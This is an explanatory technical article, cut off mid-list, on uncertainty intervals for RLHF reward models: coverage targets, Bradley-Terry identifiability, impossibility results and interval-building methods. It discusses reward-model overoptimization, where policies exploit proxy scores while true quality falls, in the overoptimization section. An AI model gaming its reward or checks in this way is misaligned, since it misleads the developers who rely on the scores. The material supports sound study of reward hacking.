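# Uncertainty intervals in reward models: measured coverage and the quality of the trained policy

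## Reward models, uncertainty intervals and policy training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores how good a response is to a prompt. Developers use these scores to train large language models. The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the reward model learned from human judgments. Some developers use judgments from another AI model instead. The language model being trained is called the *policy*, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt.

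The score is an estimate based on a finite number of judgments by people who sometimes disagree, and the responses they judged may not resemble what the policy will write later. So it helps to distinguish the *proxy reward*, the number that the reward model outputs, from the *true reward*, the quality that the number should track. Some reward models also output an interval around the score, such as 0.4 to 2.0, which should contain the true reward with a stated probability.

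### Training a reward model

Annotators usually compare answers, because picking the better of two takes less effort than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Asked to name the South African president, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer.

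Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a statistics paper of 1952, in which the probability of preferring response $y$ to response $y'$ for a prompt $x$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-))$, where $\hat r$ is the proxy reward, $y^+$ the preferred response and $y^-$ the rejected one.

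Suppose the reward model gives two answers scores of 2.0 and 1.0. The difference of 1.0 corresponds to a preference probability of about 0.73. If the annotator preferred the higher-scoring answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$, and training pushes the scores a little further apart. If the annotator preferred the other answer, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores in the opposite direction nearly three times as strongly. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would have produced the same losses. Comparisons determine the differences between rewards but not their zero point, which makes it harder to put an interval around a single score.

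Ratings avoid that problem. An annotator grades one response at a time, and the reward model learns to predict the grade by regression, for instance by minimizing squared error. One rubric in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives 1 to a summary with no relevant information and 7 to a summary with all the important information. Such a scale has a fixed zero and a fixed unit, although one annotator may give a 5 where another would give a 6.

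### Optimizing a policy against it

The way to use a reward model that takes the least compute is *best-of-N* sampling, which doesn't change the policy's parameters. The policy generates N responses, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, so a larger N selects more strongly for high scores.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. It starts from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, typically a model that has already learned to follow instructions from human demonstrations, and looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

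$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term contains the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from the reference policy. The *density ratio* of a response is its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that ratio over responses that the trained policy writes. It is measured in nats and is zero at the start of training. Best-of-N sampling also shifts the distribution of responses, by $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats according to the usual formula, which is about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000.

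The constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the objective penalizes moving away from the reference policy. The optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(\hat r(x,y)/\tau)$, so errors in the score $\hat r$ have an exponential effect. With $\tau = 0.1$, a response whose score is half a point too high becomes about 150 times more probable, relative to other responses, than it should be.

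Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common algorithm for this. It samples responses from the current policy, compares each reward with a prediction from a second network (the value function), and raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds the prediction. It also clips the ratio between new and old probabilities to keep each step small. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces the value function's prediction with the average reward of a group of responses sampled from the policy for the same prompt. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the GRPO update, so the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry scores doesn't affect training.

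### Overoptimization and the gold-reward experiment

When a policy is optimized hard enough against a reward model, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true reward falls. This stage of training is called *overoptimization*. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. By 2022 researchers had often seen overoptimization but had hardly measured it, because tracking the true reward through a training run takes many human labels.

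In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided the cost by replacing people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true, or "gold", reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They held out a tenth of the pairs and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimized a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against the proxies, using best-of-N and PPO, and recorded both the proxy and gold scores during optimization.

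The gold score rose and then fell, and simple curves fitted it. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, they found

$$R_{\text{BoN}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects the early gain and $\beta$ the rate at which it erodes, with separate values for each method. For best-of-N the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to N = 1,000, about 6 nats, and only then tested it at N = 60,000, about 10 nats, which makes it a real prediction and not just a fit.

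Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$. More training data also helped, though less regularly, and proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy of 6 billion parameters did not overoptimize more than the smaller one, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty in PPO worked like early stopping, because the policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence but stopped earlier on it. Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. PPO also required far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a comparable gain, so KL divergences from the two methods are not directly comparable.

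A proxy may look better against a gold model than it would against people, because the gold model's labels here contained no noise and reward models tend to resemble one another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not cover any mismatch between the labels annotators give and what people actually want.

The experiment is four years old and used GPT-3-era models. Later work has supported the rise and fall better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that update the policy directly on preference pairs, without training a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score. The reinforcement-learning formula fit the results with half the error of a curve quadratic in KL divergence, but a curve quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-N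 formula, fit about as well.

The 2022 paper gave no clean law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one based on a larger version of the experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold reward grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This growth is slow, since $\sqrt{\log M}$ rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxies, a plain $\log M$ fits almost equally well ($R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula. Their theory also explains why reward at first grows with the square root of KL divergence, and it implies that the KL budget should grow only as fast as $\log M$. The experiments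 selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy, and the law has yet to be tested with human labels and real policy training.

Gao and colleagues guessed in 2022 that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for it. Another recent result is harder to reconcile with that guess. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested judges that read two stories and name the better one, some after reasoning and others by giving only a verdict. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with a 32-billion-parameter gold evaluator on held-out pairs more often than the verdict-only judges did. Yet the verdict-only judges trained better policies, according to the same evaluator, in seven of eight matched settings. When the judges and policy all had 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with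 the verdict-only judge peaked at an Elo rating (computed from pairwise wins) of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460.

The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited check with a different learned judge was inconclusive. Still, accuracy on a fixed set of pairs poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy.

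### Intervals, coverage and width

An uncertainty-aware reward model returns a lower bound $L(x,y)$ and an upper bound $U(x,y)$ along with its score. The *nominal level* is the stated probability that the interval contains the true reward, for example 90%. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which it actually does, and *width* is $U - L$. A 90% interval of 1.2 ± 0.8 has a width of 1.6, and if the stated level is correct, about 900 of every 1,000 such intervals contain the true reward. High coverage alone does not make intervals useful, because an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains the true reward but gives no information about it.

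Many methods compute the interval as the score plus or minus a constant times an uncertainty estimate, as described in *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods from ETH Zurich. The estimate may be the standard deviation among the scores of several reward models that started training from different random parameters. This formula does not guarantee that a given constant yields 90% coverage. Conformal prediction does aim for a stated coverage level, and it sets the size of the interval from errors on held-out labelled data.

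Uncertainty about a reward has two sources. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from limited data and shrinks as more data are collected. *Aleatoric* uncertainty comes from variation in the judgments themselves, because annotators disagree and the same annotator may choose differently on another day. If 730 of 1,000 annotators prefer response A, the preference probability is known to within a few percentage points, but the next annotator still has roughly a one-in-four chance of preferring B.

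For a single preference label $Y$ (1 if the annotator prefers A, 0 otherwise), the variance splits into two parts:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_\theta(p_\theta)}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[p_\theta(1-p_\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}},$$

where $p_\theta$ is the preference probability according to a reward model with parameters $\theta$. Take two equally plausible reward models, one giving 0.6 and the other 0.9. The epistemic part is 0.0225 and the aleatoric part 0.165. Finding out which model is right would remove only about an eighth of the variance in the next label.

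How this affects a reward interval depends on the assumed model. Under Bradley-Terry, each response has one fixed reward and only the choice between responses is noisy. *RewardUQ* therefore treats uncertainty about the reward as purely epistemic, and enough data should shrink the interval to a point. Other researchers model the reward itself as a normal distribution with its own variance, in which case the interval stays wide no matter how many labels are collected.

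"Coverage" also has an unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning theory, where it describes how well the training data represent the responses a policy produces and does not involve intervals. Aouad and colleagues use this meaning when they mention an earlier proof that a cautious method succeeds "under a coverage condition". *Data support* is a less confusing name for it. If the reference policy writes a response once in 10,000 attempts and the trained policy writes it once in ten, the density ratio is 1,000, and the annotators have probably seen very little like it. Intervals can have 90% coverage on the reference policy's responses even when data support for the trained policy is poor, and good data support does not correct intervals that are too narrow.

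### Right on held-out data, wrong for the optimizer

A reward model's 90% intervals can contain the true reward for exactly 90% of held-out responses and still miss it for the one response that the user sees. If a policy samples 100 responses to a prompt, around ten of the intervals will miss. Suppose nine of those are too low or only slightly too high, and the tenth belongs to a response scored two points above its true reward. Best-of-100 may well pick that response.

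Liu and colleagues similarly argue that, for scores in general, the error that matters is the one at the response the optimizer picks, and that this error can be large even when the average error over the observed comparisons is small. Training adds a further problem because it moves the policy towards responses that were rare or absent in the held-out data, where nobody has checked the intervals. Pessimism, which means optimizing the lower bound instead of the score, is the obvious remedy, but it needs a lower bound that holds for those responses.

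Held-out tests alone cannot show whether 90% coverage at the start of training leads to a better policy at the end, or how much of that coverage remains by then. *RewardUQ* deliberately used only such tests, to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the complications of reinforcement learning. The reversal that Raychev and colleagues observed did involve training, but it concerned the accuracy of verdicts, not intervals, so neither study answers these questions.

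## What a reward interval is supposed to contain

Suppose a reward model gives a summary an interval from 4.8 to 5.6 on a seven-point scale. Annotators grade in whole numbers, so the interval contains the next annotator's grade only if that grade is a 5. The average grade from a thousand annotators could easily fall inside it. Either quantity could be called the "true reward", and the interval has different coverage for each. Anyone who reports coverage therefore has to state which quantity the interval is supposed to contain, and then find data that could show when it doesn't.

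### Six possible targets

| Target | Example interval | Data that could show a miss |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator's rating | 4 to 6 | One new rating of the same response |
| Mean rating over annotators | 4.8 to 5.6 | Many ratings of the same response, from a stated population |
| Reward difference between two responses | 0.4 to 1.6 | Many comparisons of the same two responses, converted with the Bradley-Terry model |
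| Preference probability | 0.60 to 0.83 | Many comparisons of the same two responses |
| Chance that an answer is correct | 0.5 to 0.7 | Many sampled answers to the same prompt, each checked |
| A policy's average reward | 5.0 to 5.4 | Labelled responses from the policy to a random sample of prompts |

A single rating is the easiest target to test, because one new label per response shows whether the interval contains it. Lee and Barber note in *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021) that the coverage of such intervals can always be checked on held-out data, whatever method produced them.

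Some methods that aim to cover the true reward also end up targeting the next recorded score. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes its target as the unobserved true reward. But its intervals are calibrated on scores recorded in three datasets (helpfulness in HelpSteer, an overall score in UltraFeedback, severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF), so its guarantee applies to the next recorded score. UltraFeedback's feedback came from an AI model, so the target there is an AI's rating. In policy training, the method gives less weight to responses with wide intervals, on the grounds that their scores are unreliable. But disagreement among annotators (aleatoric uncertainty) also widens an interval for single ratings, even when the average is well known. The paper's main comparison measures prediction error on the least uncertain half of the test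 responses, not coverage.

The mean rating is closer to most people's idea of "quality", but it depends on whose ratings are included. If half the annotators give 3 and half give 7, an interval from 4.8 to 5.2 contains the mean but none of the ratings. In their survey, Liu and colleagues list average utility, the utility of a subgroup, a personalized utility, and an aggregate that is robust to disagreement as defensible targets. An interval could contain the mean over all of PRISM's participants and miss the mean in each of the 75 countries. The rating scale must also be bounded. On an unbounded scale, one annotator in a million could give a rating extreme enough to shift the mean, and a sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss that person. Lee and Barber prove that an interval guaranteed to contain the mean under those conditions, with no further assumptions, must have infinite expected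 width.

Under Bradley-Terry, the reward difference and the preference probability determine each other, so an interval for one can be converted into an interval for the other. An interval of 0.4 to 1.6 for the difference becomes 0.60 to 0.83 for the probability, and the two intervals have the same coverage. If Bradley-Terry does not hold, the probability still exists, but a matching reward difference may not. For example, if annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 0.6, then each preference implies a reward difference of about 0.41. The three differences add up to about 1.2, but under any assignment of rewards they would have to add up to zero. No rewards fit these preferences, even though all three probabilities can be measured.

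A particular answer to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong, so its correctness is 1 or 0, and an interval of 0.5 to 0.7 can't contain it. The chance that an answer is correct only makes sense over a set of answers, such as those the policy would write for the prompt. This chance is easy to estimate, since a program can sample and check a few hundred answers, but it changes whenever the policy does.

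The last target, a policy's average reward, is least affected by noisy labels. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, the average over 2,000 responses with one rating each has a standard error of 0.034. But each policy gives only one interval, which either contains the true average or misses it, so measuring the coverage of 90% intervals takes many policies or many repetitions of the experiment. A related target is the win rate, the probability that a response from one policy beats a response from another. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) uses the win rate of a best-of-N policy against a reference policy and shows that it can be estimated without the Bradley-Terry model, though the estimate does require preference data that represent the responses being compared.

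### Why Bradley-Terry rewards have no zero point

The obvious target, the reward of a single response, is missing from the table because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero point. Take any reward function $r$ and add a constant to it for each prompt, $r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$. Then

$$\sigma\big(r'(x,y) - r'(x,y')\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) + c(x) - r(x,y') - c(x)\big) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big).$$

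Every preference probability stays the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish $r$ from $r'$. An interval from 0.4 to 2.0 contains a reward of 1.2. Adding 100 to all the rewards for that prompt puts the reward outside the interval without changing anything observable. Coverage of the absolute reward can therefore be 100% or 0%, depending on an arbitrary choice of $c$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, says that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

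Such a miss would not harm a policy either. As with GRPO, the constant does not affect best-of-N. It also does not affect the KL-regularized optimum, because the factor $\exp(c(x)/\tau)$ cancels when the probabilities are normalized.

The remedy is to measure reward relative to something else on the same prompt. That could be a fixed comparison response, or the average over the reference policy's responses:

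$$r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[r(x,y')\big].$$

The constant cancels, and the target is again a reward difference. A policy's average Bradley-Terry reward is also meaningful only as a difference from another policy's average on the same prompts.

Ignoring the free constant can also distort the intervals. The members of an ensemble may learn different constants, and the standard deviation of their scores then includes disagreement that doesn't affect any preference. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls each member's average score towards zero. This makes the members comparable, but it doesn't create an absolute reward for the interval to contain, because an average of zero over the training pairs is another convention.

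*RewardUQ* bounds the preference probability using the largest and smallest reward differences that the two responses' intervals allow. For example, scores of 2.0 and 1.0, each ± 0.8, give a difference between −0.6 and 2.6 and a probability between 0.35 and 0.93. If the two scores share most of their error, the shared error cancels in the difference, so this range is much too wide. Computing an interval directly for the difference avoids this problem.

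Even the unit of a reward difference depends on an assumption. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let annotators differ in how closely their choices follow the reward. They multiply the reward difference by a factor $\lambda$ that depends on the annotator's characteristics and can be negative for someone who tends to pick the worse answer. Doubling every reward and halving every $\lambda$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so the researchers fix the scale by including a known term in $\lambda$. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model fixes the scale by setting $\lambda = 1$ for everyone.

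They do give intervals for the reward of a single answer, despite the argument about constants. This is possible because they assume the reward is a linear function of known features, and their conditions exclude features that depend only on the prompt. Within that family of functions, adding $c(x)$ is impossible, so each answer has one reward. The form of the model sets the zero point, and no comparison could reveal an error in it.

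### What one label per pair cannot show

Preference probabilities don't have this ambiguity, but they are hard to check. Preference datasets usually contain only one label, 0 or 1, for each pair of responses, so an interval from 0.6 to 0.8 excludes the label even when it contains the true probability.

Averaging labels over many pairs does not necessarily reveal the intervals' coverage. Suppose 1,000 pairs all have the interval 0.6 to 0.8, and annotators prefer the first response in 700 of them. That result would be expected if every pair had a preference probability of 0.7, which means 100% coverage, or if half the pairs had a probability of 0.5 and half had 0.9, which means zero coverage. The labels look the same in both cases unless something in the text distinguishes the two halves.

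The calibration test in *RewardUQ* averages in this way. It sorts the predicted bounds into bins and penalizes a bin only if the average lower bound is above the observed share of wins or the average upper bound is below it. In the example, the penalty is zero whether coverage is 100% or 0%. The methods that *RewardUQ* compared had bound errors below 0.01, so their bounds are not badly wrong on average, but their coverage of the individual probabilities could be almost anything.

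Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proved that no cleverer analysis can get around this without further assumptions. In the notation of preferences, let $X$ be a prompt with two responses, $Y$ the label (1 if the annotator prefers the first response) and $\pi(X)$ the probability that $Y = 1$. A procedure sees $n$ independent labelled cases and outputs an interval $\hat C_n(X_{n+1})$ for a new one. Call it distribution-free if

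$$\mathbb{P}\big\{\pi(X_{n+1}) \in \hat C_n(X_{n+1})\big\} \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution of } (X,Y).$$

This asks only for marginal coverage, averaged over new cases. Barber's first theorem is that any such procedure must also satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\big\{Y_{n+1} \in \hat C_n(X_{n+1})\big\} \ge 1-\alpha$$

for every distribution in which no single value of $X$ has positive probability. In other words, at the 90% level, an interval for the preference probability has to contain the label itself, a 0 or a 1, at least 90% of the time.

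This is again because two situations produce the same data. In one, every pair has a preference probability of 0.7. In the other, annotators are unanimous about every pair and favour the first response on a random 70% of pairs. If no pair appears twice, no procedure can distinguish the two situations. In the unanimous one, the probability equals the label, so the interval must contain the label 90% of the time. The procedure must behave identically in the first situation, so its intervals must contain the label 90% of the time there too.

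A second theorem gives a lower bound on the average width of a distribution-free interval. If the preference probability is 0.5 for every pair, a 90% interval has an average width of at least 0.9. At a constant 0.7 the minimum is 0.83, at 0.9 it is 0.5 and at 0.95 it is 0.25. These minimums don't depend on $n$, so they are the same for a million comparisons as for a thousand. Barber also constructed a procedure whose width approaches the bound when the underlying probabilities can be learned, so the bound is nearly as tight as possible.

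The theorem is about building intervals, but it also limits how they can be tested. Suppose a test could reliably certify, from one label per pair, that a set of narrow intervals had 90% coverage. Then a procedure could output the narrow intervals when the test passed and the interval from 0 to 1 when it failed. That procedure would be approximately distribution-free and narrow, which the theorem rules out. A given reward model's intervals may still have the coverage their developers hope for, but the developers cannot confirm this from one label per pair.

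Because text is discrete, a particular prompt and pair of responses does have positive probability. Lee and Barber worked out that case. The result depends on the effective support size $M$, roughly the number of distinct inputs that account for most of the probability. If $M$ is much larger than $n^2$, hardly any input appears twice and the minimum width stays away from zero, as before. If $M$ is much smaller than $n^2$, the width can shrink, at best in proportion to $M^{1/4}/n^{1/2}$. With 100,000 comparisons, $n^2$ is ten billion. A response with 34 places where the wording could equally well go one of two ways already has 17 billion versions, so freely generated text falls in the first case.

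### What repeats, groups and assumptions buy back

A second label per pair already helps. If every pair has a preference probability of 0.7, two annotators agree on 58% of pairs. If half the pairs have 0.5 and half have 0.9, they agree on 66%, and 1,000 pairs are plenty to tell these apart. More generally, let $\hat p$ be the predicted probability, $p$ the true one, and $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ two independent labels for the same pair. Then

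$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y_1 - \hat p)(Y_2 - \hat p)\big] = (p - \hat p)^2.$$

The noise in the two labels is independent, so it drops out and leaves the squared error of the prediction. Lee and Barber build their intervals on a version of this statistic, computed from the inputs that repeat. They then widen the intervals enough to meet the nominal level whatever the distribution of the errors, which requires very wide intervals. For example, an average error of 0.03 guarantees only that at most a tenth of the pairs have an error above 0.3.

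Finding out *which* intervals miss the true value takes far more labels. Estimating a preference probability of about 0.7 with a standard error of 0.03 takes about 230 annotators for one pair, or 115,000 labels for 500 pairs. Many preference datasets contain fewer labels than that, but an evaluator can limit this labeling to a small random sample of pairs and use it to estimate coverage for the population they came from.

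Grouping similar pairs takes fewer labels, but it estimates the group's average preference probability rather than each pair's. With one label from each of 1,000 similar pairs, that average has a standard error of about 0.015. It describes an individual pair only if the pairs in the group have nearly equal probabilities. Barber calls the typical gap between a pair's probability and its group's average the "blur". In the example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the blur is 0.2, and it cannot be measured with only one label per pair. A claim about a group can still be useful, for instance that the intervals for long coding answers are right on average, provided it isn't read as a claim about each answer.

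The narrowest intervals come from assuming a parametric model. If a logistic model with $d$ parameters is correct, the typical error in the probability shrinks like $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons, and repeats are unnecessary because every comparison informs the same parameters. Liu, Lu and Sun derive the large-sample distribution of the estimated parameters in such a model. From it they build a test of whether two answers to the same question differ in reward, which comparing the scores alone cannot provide. The theory treats $d$ as fixed while $n$ grows. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model represents text with 4,096 features, and with 100,000 comparisons $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.2 before any constants, so the large-sample approximation is doubtful. The bigger risk is that reward is not linear in those features. In that case, the intervals narrow around the wrong value as data accumulate,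 but are still reported as 90% intervals.

### Noise in the reference label

Ratings on a fixed scale raise a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a reward model estimates the mean rating of each response with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. The interval of ± 1.645 around the estimate contains the mean rating 90% of the time. An evaluator who doesn't have the mean rating collects one rating per response instead, which differs from the mean by independent normal noise, also of standard deviation 1. The gap between the estimate and the rating has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, so the interval appears to cover

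$$\mathbb{P}\big(|Z| \le 1.645/\sqrt{2}\big) \approx 75.5\%,$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The evaluator would report severe overconfidence in intervals that are exactly right. Averaging four ratings per response raises the apparent coverage to 85.9%, and sixteen ratings raise it to 88.9%.

The opposite mistake makes the interval too wide. If a developer calibrates the interval to contain 90% of single ratings, it becomes ± 2.33 and contains the mean rating 98% of the time. That is 41% wider than necessary for 90% coverage of the mean. A penalty based on such intervals would make the policy too cautious, most of all on prompts where people disagree.

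### Choosing a reference label

Repeated human ratings are the most direct evidence about a mean rating, and Liu and colleagues still call human evaluation the gold standard. Averaging removes the noise of individual annotators but not the errors they share. If none of them can spot a subtle bug, all sixteen will rate the code as fine. Averaging also does not correct for differences between the hired annotators and the population that the reward is supposed to represent.

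Checkable answers give labels with almost no noise. A program compares the answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests, and repeating the check gives the same result. The labels are still biased because the check leaves things out. Faulty code can pass an incomplete set of tests, and a correct proof may be unreadable. These labels are the best available reference for intervals about correctness, but they are close to useless for intervals about helpfulness or tone. Using them there would count intervals as misses because they measure a different quality from the one the program checks.

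A stronger reward model, like the gold model of Gao and colleagues, can score unlimited responses without noise, so an evaluator can measure coverage of the gold reward almost exactly, even late in training. Comparisons don't determine the gold model's zero point, so the evaluator has to compare reward differences or centre both models' scores for each prompt. Gao and colleagues always marked the higher-scoring response as preferred, so their labels recorded the order of the gold scores but did not encode the size of the gaps as Bradley-Terry labels would. For the proxy's reward differences to estimate the gold differences, the labels have to be drawn at random with the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities. Even then, coverage of the gold score doesn't measure the gold model's own bias relative to people.

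An AI judge, a language model prompted to grade or compare responses, has the same weakness and adds some randomness. Averaging ten of its grades reduces the randomness but not the bias. Liu and colleagues cite results suggesting that AI feedback can match human feedback for training on summarization and dialogue. This is encouraging, but it isn't evidence about coverage, because a judge can be good enough to train on and still give long answers an extra half point.

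The most damaging case is a judge that makes the same mistakes as the reward model under test. This is quite likely if both come from the same family of language models, or if the reward model learned from AI feedback. Independent errors in the label make coverage look too low, as with the noisy ratings, but shared errors make it look too high. Suppose the reward model and the judge each have errors of standard deviation 1, and a developer publishes "90%" intervals of ± 1, which contain the true reward only 68% of the time. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two models' scores has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2(1-0.8)} \approx 0.63$, so the intervals contain the judge's score 89% of the time and appear almost perfectly calibrated.

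More AI labels would only make that 89% more precise. Human ratings on a subset of the responses can expose the problem, but the reward model's errors and the judge's errors must be measured against ratings from separate groups of annotators. If one group supplied both sets of ratings, the annotators' noise would enter both sets of errors and make them look correlated.

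## How reward intervals are built

Methods for building reward intervals differ mainly in what they treat as uncertain. Ensembles and Laplace approximations measure epistemic uncertainty, which is how much the score would change if the reward model had learned slightly different parameters. Mean-variance models and quantile regression predict aleatoric uncertainty, which is how much ratings of the same response vary. None of these methods guarantees nominal coverage, so some developers add a conformal step that uses held-out labels to set or correct the interval's width.

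### Uncertainty about the parameters

Training an ensemble of several large reward models, each from its own random starting point, is expensive, so a cheaper version trains $K$ small networks, called heads, on top of one shared language model. The score is the mean of the $K$ scores, and the interval is

$$\bar r(x,y) \pm \beta\, u(x,y), \qquad u(x,y)^2 = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2.$$

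If five heads score a response 0.9, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.31. With $\beta = 1.645$, the interval runs from 0.69 to 1.71. That would be a 90% interval if the error of the mean were normal with a standard deviation of 0.31, but 0.31 only measures the spread of the heads' scores. If a shared bias toward long answers has raised all five scores by 0.8, the spread is still 0.31 and the interval misses the true reward.

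Heads on a shared language model tend to make the same errors because they use the same features and learn from the same data. *RewardUQ* counters this with a penalty that keeps each head close to its own random starting point, so the interval's width depends partly on the strength of the penalty. An ensemble can also be built from LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to the language model's layers, so that its members can learn different features. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble with a single model by switching off a random subset of the model's units each time it scores a response.

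The Laplace approximation replaces the ensemble with a formula. In its simplest form, the reward is a linear function $\theta^\top z$ of the features $z$ that the language model computes for a prompt and response, and $\theta$ has a normal prior with variance $1/\lambda$ in each direction. Training finds the most probable $\theta$. The approximation then treats the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$ as normal, with inverse covariance

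$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z_i^+ - z_i^-)(z_i^+ - z_i^-)^\top + \lambda I, \qquad u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z},$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted preference probability for training pair $i$.

Suppose that in 400 training pairs, the two responses differ by 1 in some feature, and each pair has a predicted probability of 0.5. Those pairs add 400 × 0.25 = 100 to $H$. With $\lambda = 1$, a new response with a value of 1 in that feature alone has an uncertainty of $1/\sqrt{101} \approx 0.1$. If the feature had never differed within a pair, the uncertainty would be 1. The interval is therefore wider for responses with features that did not differ within the training pairs.

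Features that depend only on the prompt are the same for both responses in a pair, so the interval for a single response partly reflects the arbitrary zero point of Bradley-Terry rewards. Replacing $z$ with the difference $z - z'$ removes this effect and gives an interval for the difference in reward.

*RewardUQ* follows earlier work in omitting the factors $p_i(1-p_i)$, because they change whenever $\theta$ changes. These factors are at most 1/4, so omitting them makes the data's contribution to $H$ at least four times too large. Where the data outweigh the prior, $u$ is then at most half its proper value, and $\beta$ must be larger to compensate. Some developers apply the approximation to an adapter's weights instead of the last layer's, which also captures some uncertainty about the features.

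### Variation in the ratings

A mean-variance model outputs two numbers for each response, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$, and treats the reward as normally distributed. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) argues that the usual single-number output cannot represent the variability of human preferences. When the labels are ratings, training can minimize

$$\log s + \frac{(r-\mu)^2}{2s^2}.$$

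A larger $s$ reduces the penalty for a large error but increases the first term, and the loss is lowest when $s^2$ equals the average squared error for responses of that kind. The 90% interval is $\mu \pm 1.645s$, which should contain about 90% of new ratings if ratings are normally distributed. For a response that half the annotators rate 3 and half rate 7, the interval would run from 1.7 to 8.3, past the top of a seven-point scale.

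Quantile regression drops the assumption of normality. The $\tau$-quantile is the value that the rating stays below with probability $\tau$, and the model learns it by minimizing the pinball loss

$$\rho_\tau(r - q) = \tau \max(0,\, r-q) + (1-\tau)\max(0,\, q-r).$$

At $\tau = 0.95$, the loss is 0.95 for an estimate one point too low and 0.05 for an estimate one point too high. Raising $q$ slightly reduces the expected loss in proportion to $0.95\,\mathbb{P}(R > q)$ and increases it in proportion to $0.05\,\mathbb{P}(R < q)$. The two effects balance when 95% of ratings lie below $q$. The 0.05 and 0.95 quantiles together form a 90% interval, which for the divided annotators would run from 3 to 7.

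Neither loss widens the interval for unfamiliar responses. For example, an answer in a language that no annotator read could get an interval as narrow as one for a routine answer. An ensemble of mean-variance models captures both kinds of uncertainty. Its members' predicted means differ more where data are scarce, and their predicted variances measure the disagreement among annotators.

### Split conformal prediction

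Split conformal prediction works with any of these models, or with one that outputs only a score. For a nominal level of $1-\alpha$, it has four steps:

1. Train the reward model on one part of the labelled data and set aside $n$ other cases as a calibration set.
2. Compute the absolute error of the score on each calibration case.
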